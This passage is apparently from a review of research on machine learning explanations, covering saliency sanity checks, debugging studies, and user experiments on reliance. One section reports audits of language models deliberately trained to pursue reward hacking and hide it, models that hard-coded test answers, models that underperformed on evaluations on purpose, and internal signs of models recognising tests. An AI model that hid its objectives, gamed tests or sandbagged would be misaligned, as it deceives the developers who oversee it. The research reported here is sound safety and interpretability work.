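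In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without a trained model. Its output closely resembled the maps from the methods that failed.

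Such a map is plausible because it outlines the bird, where a person would also look. It can't help anyone debug the weights, because it would be the same with different weights. Judging by eye was also unreliable for a method called Integrated Gradients. The bird was still visible in its maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although the scores for and against the answer were no longer related to the original ones.

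*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of *Sanity Checks* depend on which images the test uses. The 2021 paper used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, producing maps that highlighted the object that determined the label. When an image contains only one object, a map may highlight it even for a random network because there is nothing else to highlight. So a failed sanity check is a good reason to suspect a method, but it doesn't prove that the method is useless on every task.

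### Planted faults

An explanation can depend on the model and still fail to reveal the fault a developer needs to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested feature attributions against several kinds of fault in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). In one test, they pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could then classify empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the backgrounds. The attribution methods did mark the background. Their maps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to one version of the correct map, where 1 means identical.

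The methods were much worse at exposing wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training examples and compared the maps for those examples with maps from a model trained on the correct labels. The two sets looked much alike, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer couldn't use the maps to pick out the mislabelled pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They firmly rejected models that named the wrong breeds, but they judged by the names and mostly ignored the maps. They had more trouble judging the model that relied on backgrounds. With two of the three attribution methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for this one,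 and with the third it was 3 for both. Most people noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some recommended the model anyway.

The researchers in these tests had particular faults in mind, but a developer usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed a test for that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used photographs of dogs, knee X-rays, and hand X-rays, from which a model estimates the age of the bones. To plant a fault, they put a hospital tag on every training X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if the tag changed its answer less than 10% of the time. Other models learned to rely on a stripe pattern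 or a blurred background.

They tested feature attribution and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much an output depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the developer names and supplies examples of. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

Attribution maps for a faulty model highlighted the tag on X-rays that had it, but did not reliably reveal the fault on X-rays without it. The maps also highlighted the tag for sound models that ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses the tag. For the dog photographs, the sound models' maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the map that would correctly describe a faulty model. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

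They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog breed classifiers on the same 1 to 5 scale. Half the groups heard about possible misleading signals beforehand. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
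| Feature attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were given both a warning and concept activation explanations rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations of any kind lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, so explanations made people a little more wary. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people shown training-point rankings also gave the sound model a 3.

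*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a measure that can compare every type of explanation on faults nobody has named in advance, and concludes that some types may work. But a signal the measure can detect may be too faint for a person to notice. The husky experiment had better results partly because snow is easy to see, and perhaps also because the researchers directly asked the students how the classifier told the animals apart.

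### Data scientists with explanation tools

Many participants in these studies were not professionals, but Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers built six common problems into the task. Six participants had a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to plot directly, one input at a time. The other five had a more complex model and SHAP, a popular feature attribution tool.

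| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Census data from 1994 might not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| 20 wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer under three different names | 1 of 11 |

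Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They were still confident that they understood the charts, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7.

In the missing-ages example, Kaur and colleagues had changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, so the chart had a sharp spike at 38. One participant noticed the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", before deciding that it made sense. The chart was faithful to the model, which had learned that 38-year-olds earn more. But the participant took this as a fact about income rather than a fault in the data, and so treated a transparent explanation as a justification.

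A survey tested how closely 197 people with machine learning experience read the charts. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did but were no less willing to deploy it. One of them found it reasonable that college education, full-time private work, marriage and white race would predict a high income. People answered factual questions about the charts more accurately with the GAM than with SHAP, which suggests that a simpler model helps, although people still misread the GAM's charts.

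All of these participants had a tool, so the study couldn't show whether they would have done better without one. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with 119 machine learning practitioners. A control group worked with the data and the model in an ordinary programming notebook. The other groups also had fixed charts or an interactive tool. People with fixed charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve this problem and took more mental effort.

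Kaur and colleagues suggest that people stop when they have an answer that seems good enough, and that a neat chart leads them to one sooner. Experience with machine learning made no apparent difference. People who were more sceptical and less confident tended to give more accurate answers. The explanations did harm here, which makes this the most discouraging result for anyone who assumes that an explanation must help a developer. However, participants answered questions about a dataset and a model over a short session, and a developer who has spent a week on a bug may read a chart more carefully.

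### Auditing models with hidden behaviour

Language models add a difficulty because they may have learned to conceal their faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), human teams investigated a model without being told what objective it had been trained to pursue. Its makers had trained it to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a good score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

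That is a good result, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything written by researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The models also had extra training to stop them from disclosing their planted behaviours when asked.

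The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model, used whatever tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. With chat alone, one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

The most useful tools tested the target model's behaviour in unusual ways, using many varied prompts written by a helper model. Having the target continue raw text, outside the format of a conversation, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The rate was 53.2% when the target wrote the user's next message and 51.6% when it was given the first words of its reply.

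Tools that read or altered the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) did less well. Their benefit depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

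One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that often match a recognisable topic, the agent found it in 8 of 16. Features about AI governance prompted it to ask about AI policy. But the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs by writing part of the model's reply itself, with the helper model's assistance.

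The agents also had some of the same trouble as Kaur's data scientists. One model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, and the sparse autoencoder highlighted a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Another tool pushed a model's activations towards honesty, and the model often confessed to misconduct it didn't engage in. Agents that followed up these confessions wasted time, and the tool reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

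### Internal evidence before a release

Unlike planted behaviours, which are artificial, one fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 appeared by accident. These versions sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic investigated the fault before releasing the model.

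Their tool uses two adapted copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt activation. If the second copy can rebuild most of the activation, the text must contain much of the information in it.

For the prompts that produced Russian answers, the texts repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. The texts led the researchers to look for training data that could have taught the model to guess users' first languages. They found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

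No justification of a Russian answer would have led the developers to the translated prompts. Testing more prompts would have shown how often the fault occurred, but might not have suggested that translated prompts caused it. The internal explanation gave the developers a hypothesis they could check against the data, and from the data they learned what to repair.

The texts aren't fully reliable, because the training doesn't require them to be true. They can include invented details, such as the name of a king when the passage mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several words and confirm them by other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that re-investigated the model from the 2025 auditing exercise. These agents identified the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents without the tool, and could do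 so even without access to the training data that caused the behaviour.

Anthropic also used evidence from the model's internals to evaluate a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report finding unstated reasoning about how the model's answers would be graded. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods in that model's system card, lists sparse autoencoder features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Such labels need further checking, because a feature for suspicion might become active when the model is hiding something or when it is reading a detective story.

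### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A developer can test an explanation by checking whether it predicts what the model does when the input changes, without working out what every internal feature means. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that does this at scale. It samples a model's replies to real users' prompts, picks out surprising behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

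In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 model to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 replies. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 replies. It had been relying on the names "max" and "min" rather than the arithmetic.

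A developer can use this explanation to predict new mistakes, since other misleading names should cause them too, and to find a repair, such as training on functions whose names don't match what they do. A justification can't be relied on for either. If the function really had returned 2 to 9, Gemma could have relied on the names and still been right. A second model could then have worked through the arithmetic and produced a perfect justification, and the developer would have learned nothing about Gemma's reliance on names.

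Another model invented a file name when it needed one to call a tool. Its instructions told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. The developer who wrote the rule could fix this quickly.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools for interpreting a model's internals help with such predictions. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some agents could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders like the one that helped with Claude Opus 4.6, or a related tool that answers questions about activations. None of the three tools made the estimates more accurate than reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour,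 but when the feature did cause the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated this in only 0.6% of cases.

Kantamneni, Ong and Samuel Marks contributed to both papers, so this would be hard to dismiss as the work of hostile critics. The two results are compatible because an internal tool can suggest an idea that nobody had, as it did with the Russian answers, without helping an agent judge a specific idea it already has. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the agents from altering activations to see what happened, since that would have been close to running the experiment itself.

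### Whether testing is enough

These results support the objection that developers might not need explanations at all if tests of behaviour find faults as well as internal tools do, or better. Developers could run the model on thousands of inputs and fix whatever goes wrong, while users would still get justifications.

The evidence for testing is getting stronger. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model audited 32 medical prediction models using only their predictions. The researchers had planted three kinds of flaw, and the auditor found them in 96% of runs. Many of the other problems it reported were not confirmed when checked on the model, so a developer would still have had to separate real faults from false alarms. Cost is also less of an obstacle than it was, since one of Karvonen's investigations costs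 about one or two dollars.

But most of this testing is a search for transparency, like changing a postcode and running the toy lender's model again. Renaming "max" to "a" showed how Gemma had reached its answer, and nobody had to read an activation. The objection therefore counts against the idea that transparency requires looking inside a model, but it doesn't support justification, because a good argument for an output doesn't show the tester which inputs to change.

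Developers can also test a model without explanations by counting its right and wrong answers. Like evaluation on held-out data, this finds only the faults that the test inputs trigger. The religion classifier scored 94.0%, and its fault was exposed only by testing it on a new collection of web pages or by looking at the words it used. On present evidence, a developer should probably begin with varied tests of behaviour and turn to internal tools when those tests leave the cause unclear. A model's written reasoning may also offer clues, to the extent that it is faithful.

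Tests are also less reliable for models that behave differently when they are being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which testing behaviour from outside was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on evaluations. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found internal signs that the model took some conversations for tests without saying so. Nobody can check these signs directly against what the model believed, but they appeared more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This indirect evidence gives developers some reason to doubt that good results on those tests will carry over to ordinary users.

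## Experiments on how explanations affect end users

In experiments with end users, researchers show people a system's output, vary the explanation that comes with it, and record how they respond. This imitates the situation of a doctor or an investor, who usually has to make a decision with one answer and one explanation. A developer who doubts a model can also change the input and run it again.

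Researchers have measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation or feel that it helped. Acceptance is how often they go along with the system. Decision accuracy is how often they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Acceptance can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and without explanations its users accept every right answer and reject half of the wrong ones. If explanations lead them to accept every answer, acceptance rises from 85% to 100%, and wrong decisions double from 15% to 30%.

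### Auditors and their expert system

Expert systems had been able to justify their advice since XPLAIN, but for years the main evidence that this helped users was the builders' opinion. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested how explanations affected 20 practising auditors. A simulated expert system carried out auditing tasks and offered traces, justifications and strategy explanations, which describe a system's overall plan for solving a problem. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

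Although the sample was small, this result supports the view that end users want reasons rather than a list of steps. But it concerns acceptance, and doesn't show whether the auditors would have been any less convinced by a justification of a wrong conclusion. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to carry over to other fields in which decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Overreliance is also hardest to notice in those fields, because nobody finds out soon afterwards that the advice was bad.

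### Helping people choose, or selling to them

Recommender systems, which suggest books or films, make it easier to distinguish acceptance from a good decision, because the user can read the book and find out. Bilgic and Mooney used this in 2005 to ask whether explanations help people judge an item or merely promote it. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, describe their measure:

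1. Someone who has seen only the explanation gives the book or film a rating.
2. That person then reads the book or watches the film.
3. Afterwards they give it a second rating.

The measure is the first rating minus the second. If someone gives a book 5 after reading the explanation and 3 after reading the book, the explanation led them to overrate it. If they give it 2 both times, the explanation led them to an accurate rating, even if it put them off buying the book. An average of zero doesn't show that the explanations were accurate, because one reader who overrates a book by two points and another who underrates it by two points cancel out. Bilgic and Mooney also only approximated the experience of trying the item, so their second rating was not quite the reader's final opinion.

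The best explanation depends partly on the outcome measured. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) cites Bilgic and Mooney among several studies that favoured explanations based on an item's features over those based on similar customers' ratings. But in a 2000 study of film recommendations, Herlocker and colleagues found that a simple statement of similar customers' ratings was among the most satisfying explanations. People were less satisfied when given more detail about how the system worked, and a full graph of the similar customers and explanations that mentioned the model's confidence both scored lower than no explanation.

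Tintarev and Masthoff ran four studies on films and cameras. They expected explanations to work better if they mentioned the features each user cared about. Personalisation made people's judgements of the items worse, though it may have made them more satisfied. Two of the experiments used online reviews as a substitute for trying the item, but in another the participants watched the films.

An explanation can help somebody choose without being transparent. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example "It is a funny comedy", which may be all a viewer needs to know even if the system picked the film because similar viewers liked it. This is about the best case for pure justification, because viewers are the authority on what they enjoy and a bad choice wastes only an evening. A loan officer is not the authority on whether an applicant will repay, and a wrong decision has more serious consequences.

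### Roles for the evidence behind a prediction

Biran and McKeown wanted to write justifications for people who know nothing about machine learning but can judge evidence. Their method starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, as the toy lender does. For whichever answer the model gives, the method calculates two numbers for each feature:

effect = weight × the feature's value in this case

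importance = weight × the feature's average value among training examples with that answer

A feature's effect is what it contributed to the answer in this case, and its importance is what it usually contributes to that answer. The method gives a high importance rating to the smallest group of features that together supply more than 75% of the total. It does this separately for features that favour the answer and features that count against it, then applies the same cut-offs to the effects. The two ratings together determine each feature's role in the written justification.

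| | Effect strongly for | Effect weak | Effect strongly against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usually strongly for** | Normal evidence | Missing evidence | Contrarian counter-evidence |
| **Usually weak** | Exceptional evidence | Negligible | Exceptional counter-evidence |
| **Usually strongly against** | Contrarian evidence | Missing counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

The contrarian roles arise only for features that can take negative values. Missing evidence is the most original part of the scheme, because most explanations leave out features that had no effect. For example, a doctor would want to know that a program had diagnosed measles in a patient without a rash.

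The first applicant in the loan example shows how the roles work. Suppose refused applicants have average values of 0.3 for income, 0.7 for debt and 0.1 for postcode risk. In this table, positive numbers favour refusal.

| Feature | Importance | Effect | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 | 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.30 | Missing evidence |
| Postcode risk | 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.20 | 2.0 × 1.0 = 2.00 | Exceptional evidence |
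| Income | −1.0 × 0.3 = −0.30 | −1.0 × 0.5 = −0.50 | Normal counter-evidence |

Debt accounts for 81% of the importance on the refusal side, so it is the only feature there with high importance. The cut-off is 0.52, halfway between 0.84 and 0.20. The postcode's effect is far above the cut-off, and the effect of this applicant's debt is below it.

A program then uses templates to turn the roles into sentences, leaving out the negligible features. Where it can, it adds short definitions from Wikipedia for terms such as "dividend yield". For this applicant, the loan officer would learn two facts that the letter about debt concealed: the postcode gave unusually strong support to the refusal, and debt, which normally supports a refusal, gave little.

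Biran and McKeown call the result a justification, but it also serves transparency, because the roles come from the sums that the model computed. Only the Wikipedia sentences are independent of those sums. For a neural network, they suggest first fitting a linear approximation with a tool like LIME, so the roles reflect the network's own computation less directly. Correlated features are a problem even in a linear model. If several features carry the same information, the model may divide the weight among them, and each may then look negligible.

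### A trial with stock predictions

To test the method, Biran and McKeown trained a model on two years of daily prices for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The model used 23 features, such as recent returns and price/earnings ratios, to predict whether a stock would be higher or lower ten business days later. They prepared four versions of each prediction for 487 companies on 7 July 2016, for a total of 1,948 questions. One version had no explanation, one had a graphic of the main features' effects, one had the written justification, and one had both.

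The participants were 33 crowd workers with no special experience in investing or machine learning. They saw a prediction for an unnamed stock and chose whether to buy or avoid it. The two who made the most virtual money received a large bonus.

| | No explanation | Graphic | Text | Text and graphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.10% | 32.17% |
| Agreement with the model | 85.22% | 81.93% | 83.98% | 81.31% |
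| Said the information helped | 45.79% | 78.44% | 75.36% | 84.39% |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

When explanations combined text and a graphic, people were more satisfied and made more correct decisions, but they accepted fewer predictions. An explanation that merely promoted the model would have led them to accept more.

The numbers in the top row are low, though, given that guessing between two options should be right about half the time. People mostly followed the model, so the model must have been doing badly. With no explanation, people made the correct decision 23.85% of the time, so they can't have agreed with a correct prediction more often than that. They disagreed with the model in 14.78% of cases. Even if the model was right in all of those, it was right at most 23.85 + 14.78 = 38.63% of the time, compared with 58.5% on the day after its training period.

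The market rose in those two weeks. Participants who saw no explanation bought only 15.51% of the stocks that rose, and 56.57% of the stocks they bought went up. Together with the share of correct decisions, these figures imply that about 79% of the stocks rose. Someone who ignored the model and bought every stock would have comfortably outperformed every group in the trial.

The trial showed that explanations helped people using a model that was mostly wrong. When a model is wrong more than six times in ten, almost anything that makes users suspicious of it will improve their decisions. The same suspicion of a model that is right 95% of the time would mostly lead them to reject good advice.

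Suspicion alone can't explain the gain, however, because people with explanations also chose better which predictions to reject. Agreement with the model was 3.9 percentage points lower in the group with text and graphic than in the group with no explanation. If people had only rejected more predictions, and every extra rejection had been right, correct decisions would have risen by 3.9 points, but they rose by 8.3. Since every group saw the same 487 predictions, the gain can be split into a 6.1-point rise in rejections of wrong predictions and a 2.2-point rise in acceptances of right ones.

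Biran and McKeown write that the model predicted about as many rises as falls. But the participants without explanations bought only about 22% of the stocks, so they can't have agreed with such a model 85% of the time. Either the remark or one of the figures is wrong. Participants also answered an average of about 59 questions each, so a few unusually shrewd or careless people could have influenced the results. The trial is still encouraging for explanations that draw on the model's own calculations, but it doesn't test justifications written without them.

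### What readers take for transparency

If end users could tell when an explanation was transparent, a company could simply ask them. Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, asked about transparency along with the other six goals on Tintarev and Masthoff's list:

- trust
- persuasiveness
- satisfaction
- effectiveness, or helping people make good decisions
- efficiency, or helping them decide faster
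- scrutability, or letting them tell the system that it is wrong

Volunteers described the films they liked and disliked. Crowd workers then picked a film for each volunteer, as if for a friend about to board a plane, and wrote a short explanation with one of the seven goals in mind. These 702 workers wrote 7,340 explanations, and other workers voted for the best. Then 107 of the volunteers rated the winning explanations on all seven goals, not just the one the writer had aimed for.

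Ratings for trust, persuasiveness, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were correlated. Ratings for transparency and scrutability were less correlated with this group and with each other. The pattern was similar whether or not people liked the film. This suggests that when users say they trust an explanation, they may largely mean that it made them want the item being offered.

For comparison, the volunteers also rated a neutral synopsis of the film that came from a web search engine and did not mention them. The table gives some average scores, on a 1-to-4 scale, from the version of the test in which people rated one film at a time.

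| Explanation | Trust | Persuasiveness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral synopsis | 3.24 | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| Written to help with a good decision | 3.25 | 3.27 | 3.37 |
| Written to show the writer's reasoning | 3.20 | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| Written to increase trust | 2.76 | 2.64 | 2.90 |

People rated the synopsis lower for transparency because it didn't include the reason for the recommendation, but they trusted it about as much as anything else they saw. The explanations written to increase trust got the lowest trust score. Each row of results is based on about 30 ratings, so small differences mean little, and most of the differences disappeared when people rated three films at once.

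The transparency column records readers' opinions of whether an explanation "helps me to understand what the recommendation is based on", so it measures perceived transparency rather than faithfulness. Balog and Radlinski believe the writers' reasons were genuine, because the same person chose the film and explained the choice, but they had no way to check. A worker who chose *Back to the Future* because it was the only title they recognised could have written warmly about its humour and scored well. The effectiveness score is also an opinion, because people gave it without going on to watch the film.

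### Misleading explanations that predict the model well

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tried to make people trust a model that they ought to reject. The model was for bail hearings, where an American judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The researchers asked 47 law students which of 37 features a bail model should use and which it should leave out. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

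The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features that the students wanted. It was right about 83% of the time. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so the researchers could show it directly to some of the students. They gave each of the others one of three post-hoc explanations, also written as rules.

All three explanations had high "fidelity", which Lakkaraju and Bastani define as nearly always predicting the same outcome as the model. This is weaker than faithfulness, as they prove with a model whose two inputs are always equal. The model checks whether the second input is at least zero, but according to the explanation it checks the first. Their predictions always agree, so fidelity is perfect even though the explanation gives the wrong input. In real data the match is only approximate, but other facts about a defendant can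 still stand in for race, much as a postcode can, and an algorithm can search for an explanation that uses those facts and leaves out race.

In the main test, 41 of the students answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
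| Explanation | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is very large. Warning students that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes didn't prevent it. The students had legal training and sensible standards, and they applied those standards to the information they were shown. The students who saw the real rules, or an explanation that mentioned race and gender, mostly made the decision that their own standards required. This is good evidence that transparency can help end users as well as developers, at least when the model is small enough to read.

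This is also a problem for Zerilli's proposal that an explanation should let people predict what a system will do. The misleading rules correctly predicted about 98% of the model's decisions, but someone who relied on them would never have thought to complain about race.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried one remedy on six more students, who could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the idea is reasonable, because it is harder to hide a feature from someone who can ask about it by name.

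### Explanations and sources from language models

Chatbots usually explain their answers whether or not the user asks. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these explanations affect people's decisions. They define an explanation as the supporting details for an answer, without assuming that these details describe how the model reached it, so they tested justifications.

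The 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a prepared response from an imaginary model called Theta, which was right half the time. The response came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The first two columns of figures below are from the experiment. The last two are calculated from them and give the share of correct decisions, first with Theta and then with a model that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would respond to that model in the same way.

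| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions, Theta | Correct decisions, better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made users more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so they caused overreliance. Decisions still improved slightly overall because the increase was larger for right answers. Sources alone made users more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

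With a model as inaccurate as Theta, sources alone led to the most correct decisions. With a model that is right more than about 57% of the time, adding the explanation would lead to more correct decisions, because it would make fewer wrong answers convincing. Kim and colleagues also note that sources alone may be worse when a model is much more accurate than its users. It is unclear whether people would behave the same way with a better model. Even if decisions improved on average, some people would still act on the remaining wrong answers.

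Participants' opinions of the explanations didn't reflect any of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave explanations without sources an average rating of 5.52 for justifying a right answer and 5.51 for justifying a wrong one. Muralidharan and Savulescu replied to the objection about bogus justifications that a reader may spot the flaw that any argument for a wrong answer must contain. But these participants, who were not experts in the subjects, didn't distinguish between the two kinds of explanation in their ratings.

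People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, 3 did so. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Since there were only three contradictory explanations, the particular questions may also have contributed to the difference.

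Sources helped partly because people could check them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. The sources in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate, but the sources chatbots give sometimes aren't.

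Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them about its explanations. Nine thought its responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers, often because they came in steps or cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models flatly disagreed. One thought ChatGPT had learned to give "answers that look like an explanation" because people find those useful. End users may therefore mistake a justification for transparency even when nobody has presented it that way.

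### Arguments for and against an answer

Newer language models write out reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared such reasoning with explanations written after the answer. They gave 125 high school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The graduates could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong.

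The experiment had five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only R1's answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with either R1's written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answer |
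|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not asked |
| Written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often, and they still accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. This result is promising for justifications that show users where the case for an answer is weak.

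Palod and colleagues call written reasoning and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative". Their results for written reasoning are more favourable than that description suggests. It raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. People who saw written reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly overall, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance, and the ranking of the methods may well change in a larger trial.

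The results in the last column are harder to dismiss. People thought the one-sided argument was the best guide to how the AI had reached its answer. But V3 wrote that argument about an answer from R1, so the argument could not have described steps V3 took to reach the answer. R1's written reasoning ranked last, although it was the only text in the experiment that R1 had produced on the way to its answer. Whether written reasoning is faithful is a separate question, but users evidently can't answer it by choosing the account that seems most enlightening.

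People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they rated the written reasoning as helpful, and 35.6% when they didn't. They were right more often when they didn't find the reasoning helpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). Perhaps muddled reasoning tends to accompany wrong answers. If so, tidying it up for users would remove a useful warning.

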